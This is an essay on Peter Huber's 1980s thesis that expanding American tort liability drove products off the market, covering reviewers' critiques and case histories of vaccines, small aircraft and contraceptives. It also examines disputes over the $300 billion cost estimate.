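# Peter Huber's liability crisis thesis and its use as a precedent for AI liability

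## What Huber argued and how reviewers received it

Peter Huber's *Liability: The Legal Revolution and Its Consequences* (1988) is a book for general readers about American accident law. Huber argued that from about 1960 the courts made it much easier for injured people to sue, and that this raised prices, made insurance scarce and drove useful products off the market. Lawyers and economists have disputed this ever since. Some writers on AI policy now cite the episode as a warning against making AI developers broadly liable for the harm their systems cause.

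Huber (1952–2021) became a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT at 23, according to a profile in City Journal, and then graduated from Harvard Law School and clerked for Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sandra Day O'Connor. He became known as a critic of the courts while a senior fellow at the Manhattan Institute, the free-market think tank that publishes City Journal.

### The legal terms

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for damages. Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for injuries from defective products.

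Suppose a woman buys a stepladder and breaks her wrist in a fall when a badly welded rung gives way. If only contract law applies, she can claim only from the shop that sold her the ladder, and only what the terms of sale promised. If those terms exclude injuries, she may get nothing. Under negligence, which is liability only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, she can sue the manufacturer, but she has to prove carelessness, such as a skipped inspection. If the manufacturer inspected every rung properly and nobody could have seen the flaw, she loses. Under strict liability, the manufacturer has to pay however careful it was, as long as she proves that the rung was defective and that the defect caused her fall.

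Now suppose the weld was sound and the ladder tipped over because the whole model has narrow feet. This is a design defect, a danger that every unit of the product shares. Clune (2024) explains in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that a jury can spot a manufacturing fault by comparing the broken unit with others from the same line, but in a design case the whole line has the flaw. The jury needs another standard for how wide a ladder's feet should be, and American courts have never quite agreed on one.

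### Huber's history of the law

Huber's account begins with contract law. In *Courting Danger* (Reason, 1989), adapted from the book, he observed that most accidents happen between people who have already dealt with each other, such as a patient and a surgeon or a passenger and an airline. Courts used to let the two sides agree in advance who would bear a loss, and then held them to the bargain. In the 1950s and early 1960s, he wrote, judges stopped doing this. They reasoned that a customer who cannot renegotiate a printed form has not really agreed to it. Huber mocked this reasoning as the "flypaper theory of contracts", in which the consumer is the fly.

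Once the courts had set the contracts aside, they had to write their own rules. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court held manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. A year later the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors, put the rule into section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts, a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow but don't have to. Pushaw (2025) notes in *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* that forty-one states adopted the section within ten years. Courts then extended strict liability from faulty units to faulty designs, which Huber estimated accounted for 80 percent of product liability cases in the late 1980s.

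He also complained that courts had loosened the proof of causation they required. A plaintiff once had to show that the defendant had more likely than not caused the injury. In litigation over DES, a hormone doctors had prescribed to pregnant women, California courts let plaintiffs sue the manufacturers as a group, so a company with a fifth of the market could owe a fifth of the damages without anyone showing whose pills had done the harm. He objected, too, to the growth of awards, especially for pain and suffering and for punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant.

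Huber blamed a group of theorists he called "the Founders". *Neocontract Polemics and Unconscionable Scholarship* (Hayden 1990) reports that on page 6 of the book he named the law professors William Prosser and John Wade and the judge Roger Traynor, who wrote the *Greenman* opinion. Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner, who brought economics into the subject, followed "a decade or so later". In Huber's telling, their shared idea was to charge the cost of each accident to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, usually the company rather than the customer.

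Pushaw defends a different account, by the Yale scholar George Priest, who gave much of the credit to two professors missing from Huber's list, Fleming James and Friedrich Kessler, and who thought the drafters of section 402A had a modest aim. Of the 54 examples in their official comments, 51 concern manufacturing defects, mostly in food and products for bodily use. On this reading, the drafters had manufacturing defects in mind, and later courts extended liability to design defects. Other scholars disagree, and Pushaw concedes that nobody can be certain what the drafters intended. But if Priest was right, the Founders had not planned the part of the revolution that Huber most disliked.

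The law has also changed since 1988. Under the Third Restatement (1998), a plaintiff in a design case must show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design. Twerski and Henderson, who drafted it, say openly in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* (2009) that they were putting Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence into plain words. Under that formula, a defendant is at fault for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose wider feet add $2 to the price of a ladder and remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50,000 injury. The expected saving is $5, so the narrow design is defective, but it would not be if wider feet added $8.

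Twerski and Henderson add that most courts had been weighing risk against utility in this way for decades while still calling it strict liability. They have a stake in this claim because it vindicates their own draft. If they are right, the design law that Huber attacked was closer to negligence than its name suggested. Clune, who favors the older test of what an ordinary consumer would expect, finds less agreement among the states. By Clune's count, sixteen jurisdictions require both the weighing and an alternative design, seven use only the consumer test, and most of the rest mix the two. Either way, manufacturers today face a somewhat different law from the one in Huber's book.

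### From the verdict to the missing product

Huber accepted that the Founders meant well. But he argued that they had thought hard about how lawsuits would make companies want more safety, and had only assumed that the companies would stay in business to provide it. He thought, for several connected reasons, that many would not.

Huber's causal chain starts with unpredictable verdicts. Jurors have no training in engineering or pharmacology, and they hear experts paid by each side. Huber noted in the Reason article that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended one polio vaccine over another, and that juries awarded damages on the opposite view. In 1978 the California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof in design cases, requiring the manufacturer to show that its product was not defective.

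To set a premium, an insurer needs a record of past accidents and how courts dealt with them. Huber pointed out in *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* (1986) that a new technology has neither, so it can be hard to insure even when the hazard is small. Insurers then charge high premiums or refuse cover.

A company facing liability costs can pass them on to customers or stop selling the product. Huber called the amount that liability adds to prices the "tort tax" and put its direct burden at $80 billion a year or more. He argued that companies stopped selling products where the tax was too high, and his main examples included vaccines, small aircraft and contraceptives. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, the loss of useful products or research because firms fear being sued.

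Huber argued that liability falls harder on new products than on old ones, even when the new ones are safer. He reported that consulting engineers specified older products because newer options carried more legal risk. In 1987 Monsanto decided not to market a filler that could have replaced asbestos in brakes and was almost certainly safer. Huber added that juries more readily blame a company for something it did than for something it failed to do, so doing nothing can be the safest course legally. He also wrote that by 1985 liability made up more than 30 percent of the cost of a stepladder. He argued that people who cannot afford one stand on a kitchen chair instead, which is more dangerous, though hardly anyone sues the maker of the chair.

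The logic is sound, but how much it matters depends on how many people switch from ladders to chairs and how many falls better ladders prevent. The article has no figures for either.

### Public risks and the return to contract

The 1986 essay takes its title from the gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and gives a more general reason to distrust the courts. Huber distinguished private risks, such as car crashes and wood stoves, from public risks, such as vaccines, nuclear plants and food additives. Public risks come from mass production or central facilities, are widely spread, and are largely outside the control of the people exposed. He did not object to juries judging private risks. A drunk driver plainly makes the world more dangerous, but a somewhat risky vaccine may make it safer on balance, and finding out requires counting the people it protects as well as the people it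 injures.

Huber argued that courts hear only from the injured. People saved by a vaccine don't file lawsuits, and the manufacturer can't speak credibly for them because it will claim benefits whether or not they exist. He also argued that lawsuits concentrate on the hazards with the most available evidence. Scientists usually know most about hazards that regulators have already examined closely, so plaintiffs find their best evidence where further deterrence is least useful. He proposed that courts defer to an expert agency once it has approved a product, and that administrative funds modeled on workers' compensation pay the victims. He allowed one important exception, which was that letting juries second-guess the agency might make some sense where regulation is "casual or sporadic".

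Huber's main proposal in the book was a "return to contract, built on open warning and informed consent" (p. 216, quoted in Sykes, *Reformulating Tort Reform*, 1989). Sellers would disclose the risks, buyers would choose whether to accept them, and courts would enforce the agreement. Instead of suing, an injured customer would collect on insurance that came with the purchase. Huber's example was a proposal by drug companies to attach a policy, capped at $1 million per injury, to every dose of childhood vaccine, provided that courts would treat the offer as final. He also wanted a safe harbor, a rule that protects any defendant who has met a stated standard. A company that used warning language prescribed by the FDA or another agency could not be sued over the warning. He did not want the old law back unchanged, because it had enforced deals that rested on "blind ignorance all around".

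### What Sykes accepted and what he did not

Alan Sykes, then an assistant professor of law at the University of Chicago, reached a skeptical conclusion but accepted several of Huber's points. He agreed that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people, that courts fairly regularly impose liability where they should not, and that they had in some respects gone too far in overriding contracts. He also agreed that product liability makes the poor subsidize the rich, because everyone pays the same addition to the price but rich victims collect more for lost income.

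Sykes objected mainly that Huber had counted the costs of liability and barely looked at the benefits. In the ladder example, a manufacturer that never pays for injuries bears the $2 cost of wider feet and gets none of the $5 saving. If it has to pay for injuries, it will widen the feet. This also weakens one of Huber's favorite complaints, that lawyers take half the money, because the manufacturer responds to how much it pays, regardless of who receives it. The lawyers' time is still a cost to society, and Sykes thought Huber was right to ask whether the safety is worth that cost, but did not think he had answered the question.

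Sykes also thought Huber had chosen his evidence selectively. Huber dwelt on cases where the defense had the better argument and passed quickly over those that most commentators would call correctly decided, such as the suits over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He gave little weight to judges' power to overturn verdicts or cut awards, and he ignored the many people with modest injuries who never sue because it costs too much. He also didn't compare the United States with other developed countries. That last gap seems to me the most damaging, because the comparison is the obvious way to test whether American courts drove products off the market. A product's disappearance in America would point to American courts only if the product stayed on sale elsewhere.

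Reviewers were most critical of Huber's remedies. A seller can always disclose more, so full disclosure has no clear limit, and Huber's own chapter on warnings showed plaintiffs exploiting this. Sykes also asked why sellers had hardly ever offered fixed-sum injury contracts when courts would still have enforced them. He answered partly that customers need very different amounts of cover, and partly that such contracts save money only where the cause of the injury is clear, which it often isn't with drugs.

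Law teachers distinguish "consensual" cases from "stranger" cases. A woman who buys a ladder is a customer, and her contract with the seller could settle who pays if she is hurt. If the ladder falls on a passer-by, he has no contract with its maker or its user, and no warning on the box can count as his consent. Buyer and seller also have little reason to spend money on his safety, so the market will not protect him either. A return to contract can therefore reach only customers. For strangers, Huber's program leaves only deference to regulators, and Sykes doubted that too, because agencies depend on the companies they regulate for information and officials often hope to work for those companies later. He thought the FDA might be independent enough to deserve deference, but that Huber had made no effort to show that it, or any other agency, was.

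### Hayden and the insurance cycle

Robert Hayden was much harsher in *Law & Society Review*, calling the scholarship "unconscionable", the legal word for a contract too one-sided to enforce. His most substantial charge concerns the middle of Huber's chain. He pointed out that much of the so-called tax consists of insurance premiums, and that many of Huber's stories are about companies reacting to the sudden rise in premiums around 1986, so the reason for that rise matters a great deal.

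Commercial liability insurance did become dramatically more expensive in 1985 and 1986, some businesses could not buy it at any price, and dozens of states changed their tort laws in response, according to *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis*. Huber blamed the courts, but Hayden offered the insurance cycle as a rival explanation. Insurers collect premiums years before they pay claims and invest the money in between. When investment returns are good, they compete for premiums by cutting prices, sometimes below what the claims will eventually cost. When the losses come in, they raise prices sharply and drop risky customers. Studies by the U.S. General Accounting Office and others had traced such swings back to at least the 1920s, and some insurance executives admitted that their own underpricing was partly to blame. Huber mentioned all this only once, on page 138, where he called the question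 "unresolvable" and "of little importance".

Hayden noted that Huber's explanation and the cycle explanation could both be true. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, granted that the cycle explanation had some validity but judged the cycle too weak to account for a crisis of that size. Sykes thought that growing and uncertain liability had certainly played a part, but he expected much of the trouble to pass as actuaries gained experience with the new rules. Even on Sykes's view, a premium from 1986 is a poor measure of what the courts had done, because it also reflects a bad year for the insurance business.

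The two critics disagreed about bargaining power. Hayden faulted Huber for ignoring it, arguing that a customer facing near-identical forms from every supplier has no real choice. Sykes thought Huber was largely right on this point. If a monopolist can prevent $10,000 of expected accident costs by spending $5,000 on a better design, a buyer who knows this will pay up to $10,000 more for the safer version, so even the monopolist gains by making it. The bargain fails when buyers don't know the risk, and Sykes complained that Huber had said almost nothing about when that happens.

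Other reviews were more mixed. Johnson (1989), in *Liberating Progress and the Free Market from the Specter of Tort Liability*, found the book "often perceptive" but also full of exaggeration and caricature. Reviewers agreed with Huber most about medicines. Hayden thought the book was best on insuring new products, a problem he considered most acute for drugs that protect public health, such as the whooping cough vaccine. He could not see how a company could cope when it won one case and lost the next on essentially the same scientific evidence. Sykes, who elsewhere accused Huber of "bald assertion", called his criticism of the vaccine verdicts "telling" and noted that Congress had already acted on the problem in 1986.

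## Case histories: vaccines, small aircraft and contraceptives

### Vaccines

American children got the whooping cough vaccine as part of the DTP shot, which also protects against diphtheria and tetanus. (The P stands for pertussis, the medical name for whooping cough.) Very rarely a vaccine causes lasting harm, and in the early 1980s a growing number of parents sued over seizures and brain damage that they blamed on DTP. Between 1980 and 1984 the lawsuits against three of its manufacturers rose from 4 to 73, and the average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million, according to Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?*

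Huber argued that the courts had made vaccine companies afraid to sell their products. Some verdicts justified that fear. Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) describes two from 1984 that rested on the theory that American vaccine policy should have been different, and a company cannot guard against such verdicts by making its vaccine more carefully.

According to La Fetra's *Freedom, Responsibility, and Risk* (2003), a dose of DTP vaccine cost 11 cents in 1982 and $11.40 in 1986, and $8 of the later price paid for liability insurance. Eight companies made the vaccine in 1980 and two in 1986. La Fetra is a lawyer who argues for limits on lawsuits, but the California Supreme Court cited the same prices in 1988. The economist Viscusi also blames liability for the departure of ten of the thirteen companies that made vaccines against five serious childhood diseases.

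The $8 for insurance accounts for about 70 percent of the price increase. Even without it, the price would have risen about thirtyfold, perhaps partly because the remaining companies had fewer competitors. The $8 figure is from 1986, so some of it may reflect the insurance cycle.

Danzon and Pereira found that high fixed costs and competition on price and quality contributed to companies leaving American vaccine markets. A vaccine factory costs much the same to run however many doses it makes, so a market with low prices may support only one or two companies, with or without lawsuits. These conditions could explain why the industry was shrinking, but the hundredfold rise in the price of one vaccine over four years is hard to account for without the lawsuits.

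### The 1986 vaccine act

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, two years before Huber's book appeared, and it took full effect in 1988. The act set up a no-fault compensation scheme in which the family of an injured child files a claim against the federal government, in the Court of Federal Claims, instead of suing the manufacturer. The family doesn't have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless. An excise tax on each dose funds the scheme.

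The original tax rates roughly indicate where the danger lay. Kim and colleagues list $4.56 for a dose of DTP but only 6 cents for a dose of DT, the same shot without the whooping cough component, so nearly all the expected cost came from that component. The DTP tax was also well below the $8 that insurance had cost in 1986. The act therefore made the cost of injuries smaller and much easier to predict, though it did not eliminate it. The cost was lower partly because the scheme paid successful claimants considerably less than the average tort award, as Finkelstein points out in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004).

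The liability shield was incomplete at first. Families had to go through the scheme before suing the manufacturer, but they could reject its award and still sue. LSU Law's *The Vaccine Compensation Act* describes this as one of the law's two major flaws. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled out many of these suits by holding that the act bars design defect claims over childhood vaccines.

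Lawsuits nevertheless fell. An executive at Lederle, a DTP manufacturer, told the trade newsletter Pink Sheet that DTP suppliers faced 255 new suits in 1986 and 50 in 1989. He also said that the vaccine, including the tax, cost 13 percent less than in 1986. The price was still far above the 11 cents of 1982, since the tax alone was forty times that amount.

None of this shows that a liability shield would work equally well for other products. The FDA must examine a vaccine's safety and approve it before anyone can sell it. In *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009) argue that exempting products from liability could raise economic efficiency where the FDA regulates them, but that without the agency, less liability might leave society worse off.

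### Did the act bring better vaccines?

If fear of lawsuits had been holding back research, the 1986 act should have revived it. Finkelstein tested this by counting new clinical trials of vaccines against 32 diseases from 1983 to 1999. Three policies made vaccines against six of the diseases more profitable: the act itself, a 1991 recommendation that every infant receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, would pay for flu shots. Finkelstein compared the change in trials for those six diseases with the change for the other 26.

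Before the policies, companies had started about 0.5 trials a year for each of the six diseases. Afterwards they started about 1.2 more a year than would be expected from the comparison group, which Finkelstein calls a 2.5-fold increase. Vaccine approvals rose about seven years later. But she found no increase in patents or animal testing, and she suspected that companies were mostly testing vaccine candidates they already had.

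Her average combines all three policies, and only one of them limited liability. The counts for separate diseases are more useful here:

| Vaccine covered by the 1986 act | New trials, 1983–1987 | New trials, 1988–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough | 2 | 37 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 1 | 27 |
| Polio | 3 | 8 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 1 | 3 |

The second period is more than twice as long as the first. Adjusted for that difference, the amount of research on polio and on measles, mumps and rubella hardly changed, while research on whooping cough increased sharply. Research on diphtheria and tetanus also increased sharply, but Finkelstein counted a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease, so many of those trials are probably the same ones counted under whooping cough. Huber's thesis would predict this pattern, because the lawsuits had been worst over whooping cough vaccines.

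Scientific readiness is a second explanation that fits just as well. In 1985 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, listed the diseases for which science was ready to produce a better vaccine. The list included whooping cough but none of the other three diseases in the table. Companies might have started many of the trials without the act.

Kim and colleagues used records for 25 types of vaccine between 1980 and 1995 to separate the effects of the 1986 act from those of policies that raised demand. The act increased production by about 4 million doses a year for each type it covered, but had no clear effect on prices or clinical trials. When Medicare began paying for a vaccine, production rose by as much as 20 million doses and companies started about three more trials a year. This suggests that paying for vaccines encourages research more than protecting companies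 from lawsuits does. However, Kim and colleagues left out trials of combination vaccines, which made up more than half of the increase that Finkelstein found, so they may have missed some of the act's effect.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that the act kept existing vaccines in production, but weaker evidence that it led to new ones.

### Small aircraft

General aviation is all flying outside the airlines and the armed forces, from crop-dusting to private trips. American manufacturers shipped 17,811 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to Viscusi. *Planes, claims and automobiles* (Works in Progress, 2022) reports that the industry's liability payments rose from $24 million in 1977 to more than $200 million in 1985. Cessna stopped selling single-engine piston planes in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991. Cessna's chief executive blamed product liability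 and said production would resume if the law improved.

Aircraft manufacturers are unusually exposed to lawsuits because their products last so long. The average general aviation plane is over 24 years old, and thousands built in the 1930s and 1940s are still flying, according to *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008). Before 1994, a crash victim could sue a manufacturer over any plane it had ever built. Insurers call this a long tail of claims. If sales collapse, a manufacturer loses income from new planes, while its old ones keep flying and sometimes crash.

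Some of the lawsuits look hard to defend. In *Bybee v. Cessna*, a pilot overloaded a two-seat trainer and crashed it into a building. The third occupant, a small boy carried illegally, had no seat or belt. A court ordered Cessna to pay the boy $1 million. Viscusi writes that victims or their families sued after 90 percent of crashes, although pilot error caused 85 percent of accidents. Helland and Tabarrok cite an estimate that only about a third of accidents led to litigation.

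Tarry and Truitt (1995), in *Rhetoric and Reality*, accept that the industry faced many frivolous suits, but they also describe cases it preferred not to discuss. The worst involved the Beech Bonanza, a popular plane with a V-shaped tail. About 250 of them broke up in the air, killing more than 500 people. An otherwise identical Bonanza with an ordinary tail broke up less than one-twentieth as often. Government investigators were recommending a redesign by 1956, and an internal Beech study in 1958 found that an ordinary tail would add $1,047 to the cost of producing each plane. Beech acted only after losing a lawsuit in 1985. Sykes accused Huber of leaving out this safety benefit of liability.

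### Other reasons for the collapse in sales

The industry's best-known statistic was that liability cost $70,000 to $100,000 for every new plane. Tarry and Truitt explain that manufacturers got this figure by dividing their yearly insurance bill by the number of new planes sold, although the insurance covered every plane in service. Suppose a company pays $20 million a year for insurance, sells 200 new planes and has 100,000 in service. Its insurance costs $100,000 per new plane but only $200 per plane in service. If sales fall by half, the figure per new plane doubles even if there are no additional lawsuits.

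The company still has to pay the $20 million, so the burden was real. But the statistic was partly a result of the fall in sales, so it is poor evidence of what caused that fall.

The timing doesn't fit Huber's explanation very well either. Works in Progress points out that aircraft shipments began falling sharply in 1980, but a Justice Department working group found that liability insurance stayed easy to get, at declining cost, into the early 1980s. There were several other causes at the time. Fuel prices jumped in 1979, the prime lending rate reached 19 percent in 1981, and the economy shrank in 1982. Sales of other expensive recreational machines that burn a lot of fuel collapsed too. Shipments of recreational vehicles fell 75 percent between 1978 and 1980, and spending on private boats fell 66 percent between 1979 and 1982.

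Manufacturers had also built too many planes in the late 1970s. Tarry and Truitt trace this partly to dealers who bought planes hoping to resell them as prices rose, and partly to flight schools, which ordered more planes when veterans rushed to take subsidized lessons because they expected the government to end the subsidy. A few years later, many cheap used planes were for sale. Then Congress removed the tax breaks that had made a new plane cost a buyer about the same as a recent used one.

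The industry had been through similar slumps before. Production fell from nearly 16,000 planes in 1966 to under 8,000 in 1970. Tarry and Truitt conclude that lawsuits were "not the sole or even the most important cause" of the later decline, though they made it deeper and perhaps longer. That seems right, although nobody has separated the causes statistically. The slump of the late 1960s ended within a few years but the one after 1980 did not, so it must have had a more lasting cause than a recession. Lawsuits and the stock of used planes are both possible causes.

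### The 1994 aviation act

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred product liability claims against manufacturers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was more than 18 years old. A new part has its own 18-year limit, starting the day it is installed. About two-thirds of the fleet was already past the limit, so the act immediately removed most of the manufacturers' liability for old planes. Helland and Tabarrok cite government figures showing that lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

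Cessna began making small piston planes again, and Piper came back in 1995, reorganized under a new name. Shipments reached 2,137 in 2003, more than double the 1994 figure but only 12 percent of the 1978 figure. If lawsuits had been the industry's main obstacle, the recovery would have been stronger. Supporters of the liability explanation can reply that the act left manufacturers fully exposed to lawsuits over newer planes, including every new one they sold.

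The act also gave Helland and Tabarrok an unusually good way to study safety. Normally it is hard to tell how liability affects accidents, because it changes the behavior of manufacturers and customers at the same time. But a manufacturer can do little about the design of a plane it sold 18 years ago. When the plane turns 18, the owner loses the right to sue but the design stays the same, so any change in the accident rate is probably due to something the owner or pilot is doing.

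Helland and Tabarrok sampled 20,000 planes from the federal registry, covering 1982 to 2003, and allowed for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. The loss of the right to sue over a plane reduced its chance of an accident in a given year by about 11 percent, from roughly 7 in 1,000. They got almost the same result when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the act had passed. When they reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the act in 1987, the effect vanished, as it should if the real act was the cause. They reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2012.

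Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Pilots of planes past the cutoff wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often than pilots whose planes were still covered. They also flew much less at night, when flying is more dangerous. Some owners stopped flying their planes altogether, so part of the fall in accidents came from less flying, which people who enjoy flying would count as a loss.

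The study supports Huber's general point that more liability does not always mean more safety. But it measured the care that owners take, and Huber's main claim was about new products. Helland and Tabarrok held the design of the plane constant, so they could not test whether manufacturers who face fewer lawsuits invent more, or whether they become less careful, as the history of the Bonanza suggests they might. The Bonanza in the 1985 case was 23 years old when it crashed, past the age at which the act now stops most claims.

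### Contraceptives

Huber wrote that lawsuits had driven comparatively safe contraceptives off the market, referring to intrauterine devices (IUDs), which a doctor places in the womb. The Dalkon Shield, an IUD sold in the early 1970s, should be considered separately from the others because it caused serious pelvic infections, and a legal system should remove products like that. About 210,000 people eventually made claims over it, and Sykes noted that most commentators think the courts decided those cases correctly.

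The Copper-7 is a much better example for Huber. Its manufacturer, G. D. Searle, spent $1.5 million in a single year defending four lawsuits and won all of them. That was almost 14 percent of the device's sales, which were only $11 million a year, so Searle stopped selling it, according to Viscusi. A drug with ten times the sales could easily have covered the same fees, which suggests that lawsuits are most dangerous to useful products with small markets.

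The two stories may be connected. La Fetra quotes two legal scholars who argued that once courts find one birth control device harmful, people assume all similar devices are too. If so, deserved liability for a bad product can drive a better one off the market. Courts could reduce this problem by judging each device on its own evidence, without shielding the whole industry.

In 1990 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported on why contraceptive research had slowed. According to Viscusi, it concluded that the United States had fallen a decade behind Europe, partly because of rising liability costs. This is the kind of international comparison that Sykes had found missing from Huber's book, and it supports Huber's thesis. But America and Europe also differ in drug regulation, research funding and how politically controversial birth control is, so one can't tell from the gap how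 much of the delay came from lawsuits.

Bendectin, which writers often mention alongside these products, was a drug for nausea in pregnancy, not a contraceptive. It drew more than 2,000 lawsuits and belongs in a discussion of medicines and scientific evidence in court.

### What three industries can prove

These histories show that companies stopped selling useful products and that many of them blamed lawsuits. The complaint was common among executives generally. La Fetra cites a 1987 survey of 101 senior executives in which 62 percent said that innovation had suffered in recent years, and 91 percent of those named fear of liability suits as the main reason. But companies had an interest in blaming lawsuits. Vaccine companies had lobbied for protection from liability for more than a decade before 1986, and aircraft manufacturers campaigned for theirs for almost fifteen years. Searle's legal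 bills are stronger evidence than what executives told surveys or congressional committees.

A larger problem is that these industries are not a random sample. They became famous because they had trouble with lawsuits. Sykes made a similar complaint about Huber's verdicts, which he said Huber had picked to suit his argument. The industries are also unusual in ways that make lawsuits more damaging. Vaccines go to millions of healthy children and used to sell for pennies, small planes stay in use for half a century, and the Copper-7 earned very little. Medical implants may be similar. But thousands of other manufacturers faced the same courts and the same strict liability in the 1980s, and most kept selling their products. Case histories cannot show how many of those companies gave up on something useful. Finding out requires data from many industries.

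## Statistical evidence: the cost of lawsuits, research spending and patents

Huber's book put the direct cost of tort liability at at least $80 billion a year, but his much larger figure of $300 billion for the total cost became the best-known statistic in the dispute. Vice President Dan Quayle told a business audience in October 1991 that the legal system cost Americans "an estimated $300 billion a year". The White House was still using the figure in 1992 to argue for limits on lawsuits.

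### Where the $300 billion came from

Marc Galanter, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, traced the $300 billion figure to its origin, and Williams (1992) retold the story in *What Dan Quayle Doesn't Know about Punitive Damages*. Quayle got the number from a report by the President's Council on Competitiveness, which he chaired. The council seems to have taken it from a Forbes article, which got it from Huber. Huber had started from a single sentence by a businessman, Robert Malott, who said at a 1986 round table that the tort system's direct costs were at least $80 billion a year. Malott offered no evidence for this. Huber multiplied the $80 billion by 3.5, which gives $280 billion, or roughly $300 billion.

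The 3.5 ratio came from an American Medical Association study of malpractice, which compared the cost of changes in how doctors practiced with the rise in their insurance premiums. Huber assumed the same ratio held for every other kind of liability, and it is hard to see why it would. For example, a motorist who pays $1,000 a year for liability insurance does not spend another $3,500 on driving more cautiously. Williams, as president of the Arkansas Trial Lawyers Association, had an obvious interest in discrediting the number, but he could quote Huber's admission that the medical study was "biased, no doubt".

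The council was also careless with Huber's story of a psychic who won about $1 million after claiming that a CAT scan had destroyed her powers. According to Galanter's *An Oil Strike in Hell*, Huber wrote that the trial judge threw out the verdict, but the council omitted this when it quoted the story.

The $80 billion figure has held up better than the multiplier. In *Liability Lies* (1995), Huber argued that the reliable measure of the system's cost is what people pay to insure against it, which he put at about $132 billion for 1992, excluding workers' compensation. The actuarial firm Tillinghast, using a similar definition, estimated $151.5 billion for 1994. Neither figure suggests that $80 billion was too high for the late 1980s. Huber conceded in the same article that estimates of the indirect costs are "inevitably imprecise".

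### What a total leaves out

Even an accurate total would not measure what liability costs the country, because it includes compensation, which only moves money from one party to another. If a company spends $100,000 on a claim and half of it reaches the injured person, the company loses $100,000, but the country loses only the $50,000 worth of work that lawyers, experts and insurers put into the case. Galanter (1996), in *Real World Torts*, cites a RAND estimate that victims receive roughly half of what is spent on tort litigation. Peter Kahn made the same objection in The Christian Science Monitor's *Pricing the US Legal System* (1992), where he cut a different estimate of the direct cost from $117 billion to less than $60 billion.

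Liability payments are indeed transfers, but that doesn't refute Huber's argument. A sales tax is also a transfer, yet it stops some people from buying things they would have bought at the lower price, and economists count those lost purchases as a real cost of the tax. The vaccines and aircraft that Huber says are missing are losses of this kind, and totals of payments and premiums don't include them.

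Kahn and Galanter also objected to how Huber treated spending on precautions. People would spend more on protecting themselves if nobody could sue, so only the extra spending that lawsuits cause should count as a cost of liability. Kahn added that liability saves money whenever the company can prevent an injury more cheaply than the customer can. He concluded that if courts put the responsibility on the right party half the time, the savings and the waste would cancel out. This holds only if the good and bad decisions involve similar sums, since one bad decision that drives a vaccine off the market could outweigh many good ones about ladders.

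Galanter's third point, which Sykes had also made about the book, was that Huber's total leaves out the accidents that liability prevents. Abolishing the tort system would save only the difference between its cost and the cost of getting the same safety and compensation another way. This also affects Tillinghast's international comparison, which found that the United States spent proportionately more than twice as much on torts as other advanced industrial countries. Those countries have larger welfare systems and regulate risks more closely. Someone whose hospital bills the state already pays has less reason to sue, and the cost appears in taxes instead of insurance premiums.

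Later totals have met the same criticism. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Who Pays for Tort Liability Claims?* (2002) put the direct cost at $180 billion a year, or 1.8 percent of GDP. In 2007 the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, announced a total of $865 billion that included "foregone benefits", and *Jackpot Justice and the American Tort System* dismissed the institute's conclusions as "without scientific merit". The Center for Justice & Democracy's *False, Inflated Drivel* attacks the US Chamber of Commerce's recent estimates for treating compensation as a cost. Car accident claims, most of them settled without a lawyer, make up $196.5 billion of the Chamber's total, or more than 44 percent.

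### Small averages and large exceptions

Galanter thought the burden was too small to do much economic harm. Product liability insurance cost 13.5 cents for every $100 of retail sales in 1993, down from 25.9 cents in 1987. These figures leave out companies that insure themselves. The fall also fits Hayden's account of the insurance cycle, since 1987 came just after the large rise in premiums.

Huber replied to this kind of statistic that anything looks tiny if you divide it by a big enough number. People often sue the makers of contraceptives and small planes, he wrote, but not the makers of toothpaste and paper clips, so an average over all of them hides the industries in trouble. He was right, but the same reasoning counts against his own $300 billion figure, which he reached by applying a single ratio, taken from doctors, to the whole economy.

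Huber and the Brookings economist Robert Litan had already looked at industries separately in *The Liability Maze* (1991), which brought together specialists on private aircraft, cars, chemicals, pharmaceuticals and the medical profession. Liability seemed to have had its greatest effects, good or bad, in these sectors, so the findings can't be extended to manufacturers in general.

According to FEE's *Book Review* (1992), by Doug Bandow of the free-market Cato Institute, the damage to innovation looked worst in small aircraft, with serious problems also in medicine and pharmaceuticals and one dramatic exception, the chemical industry. The aircraft evidence included the figure of $70,000 to $100,000 per new plane, which Tarry and Truitt later criticized in detail.

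The contributors were less sure about the effect of lawsuits on safety. Some car executives feared that if they improved a design, a jury would take the change as proof that the old one had been negligent. John Graham of Harvard thought that lawsuits often improved safety mainly through bad publicity, which put customers off dangerous products. Judith Swazey, who wrote about drugs, found "virtually no solid data" on whether litigation had made them safer.

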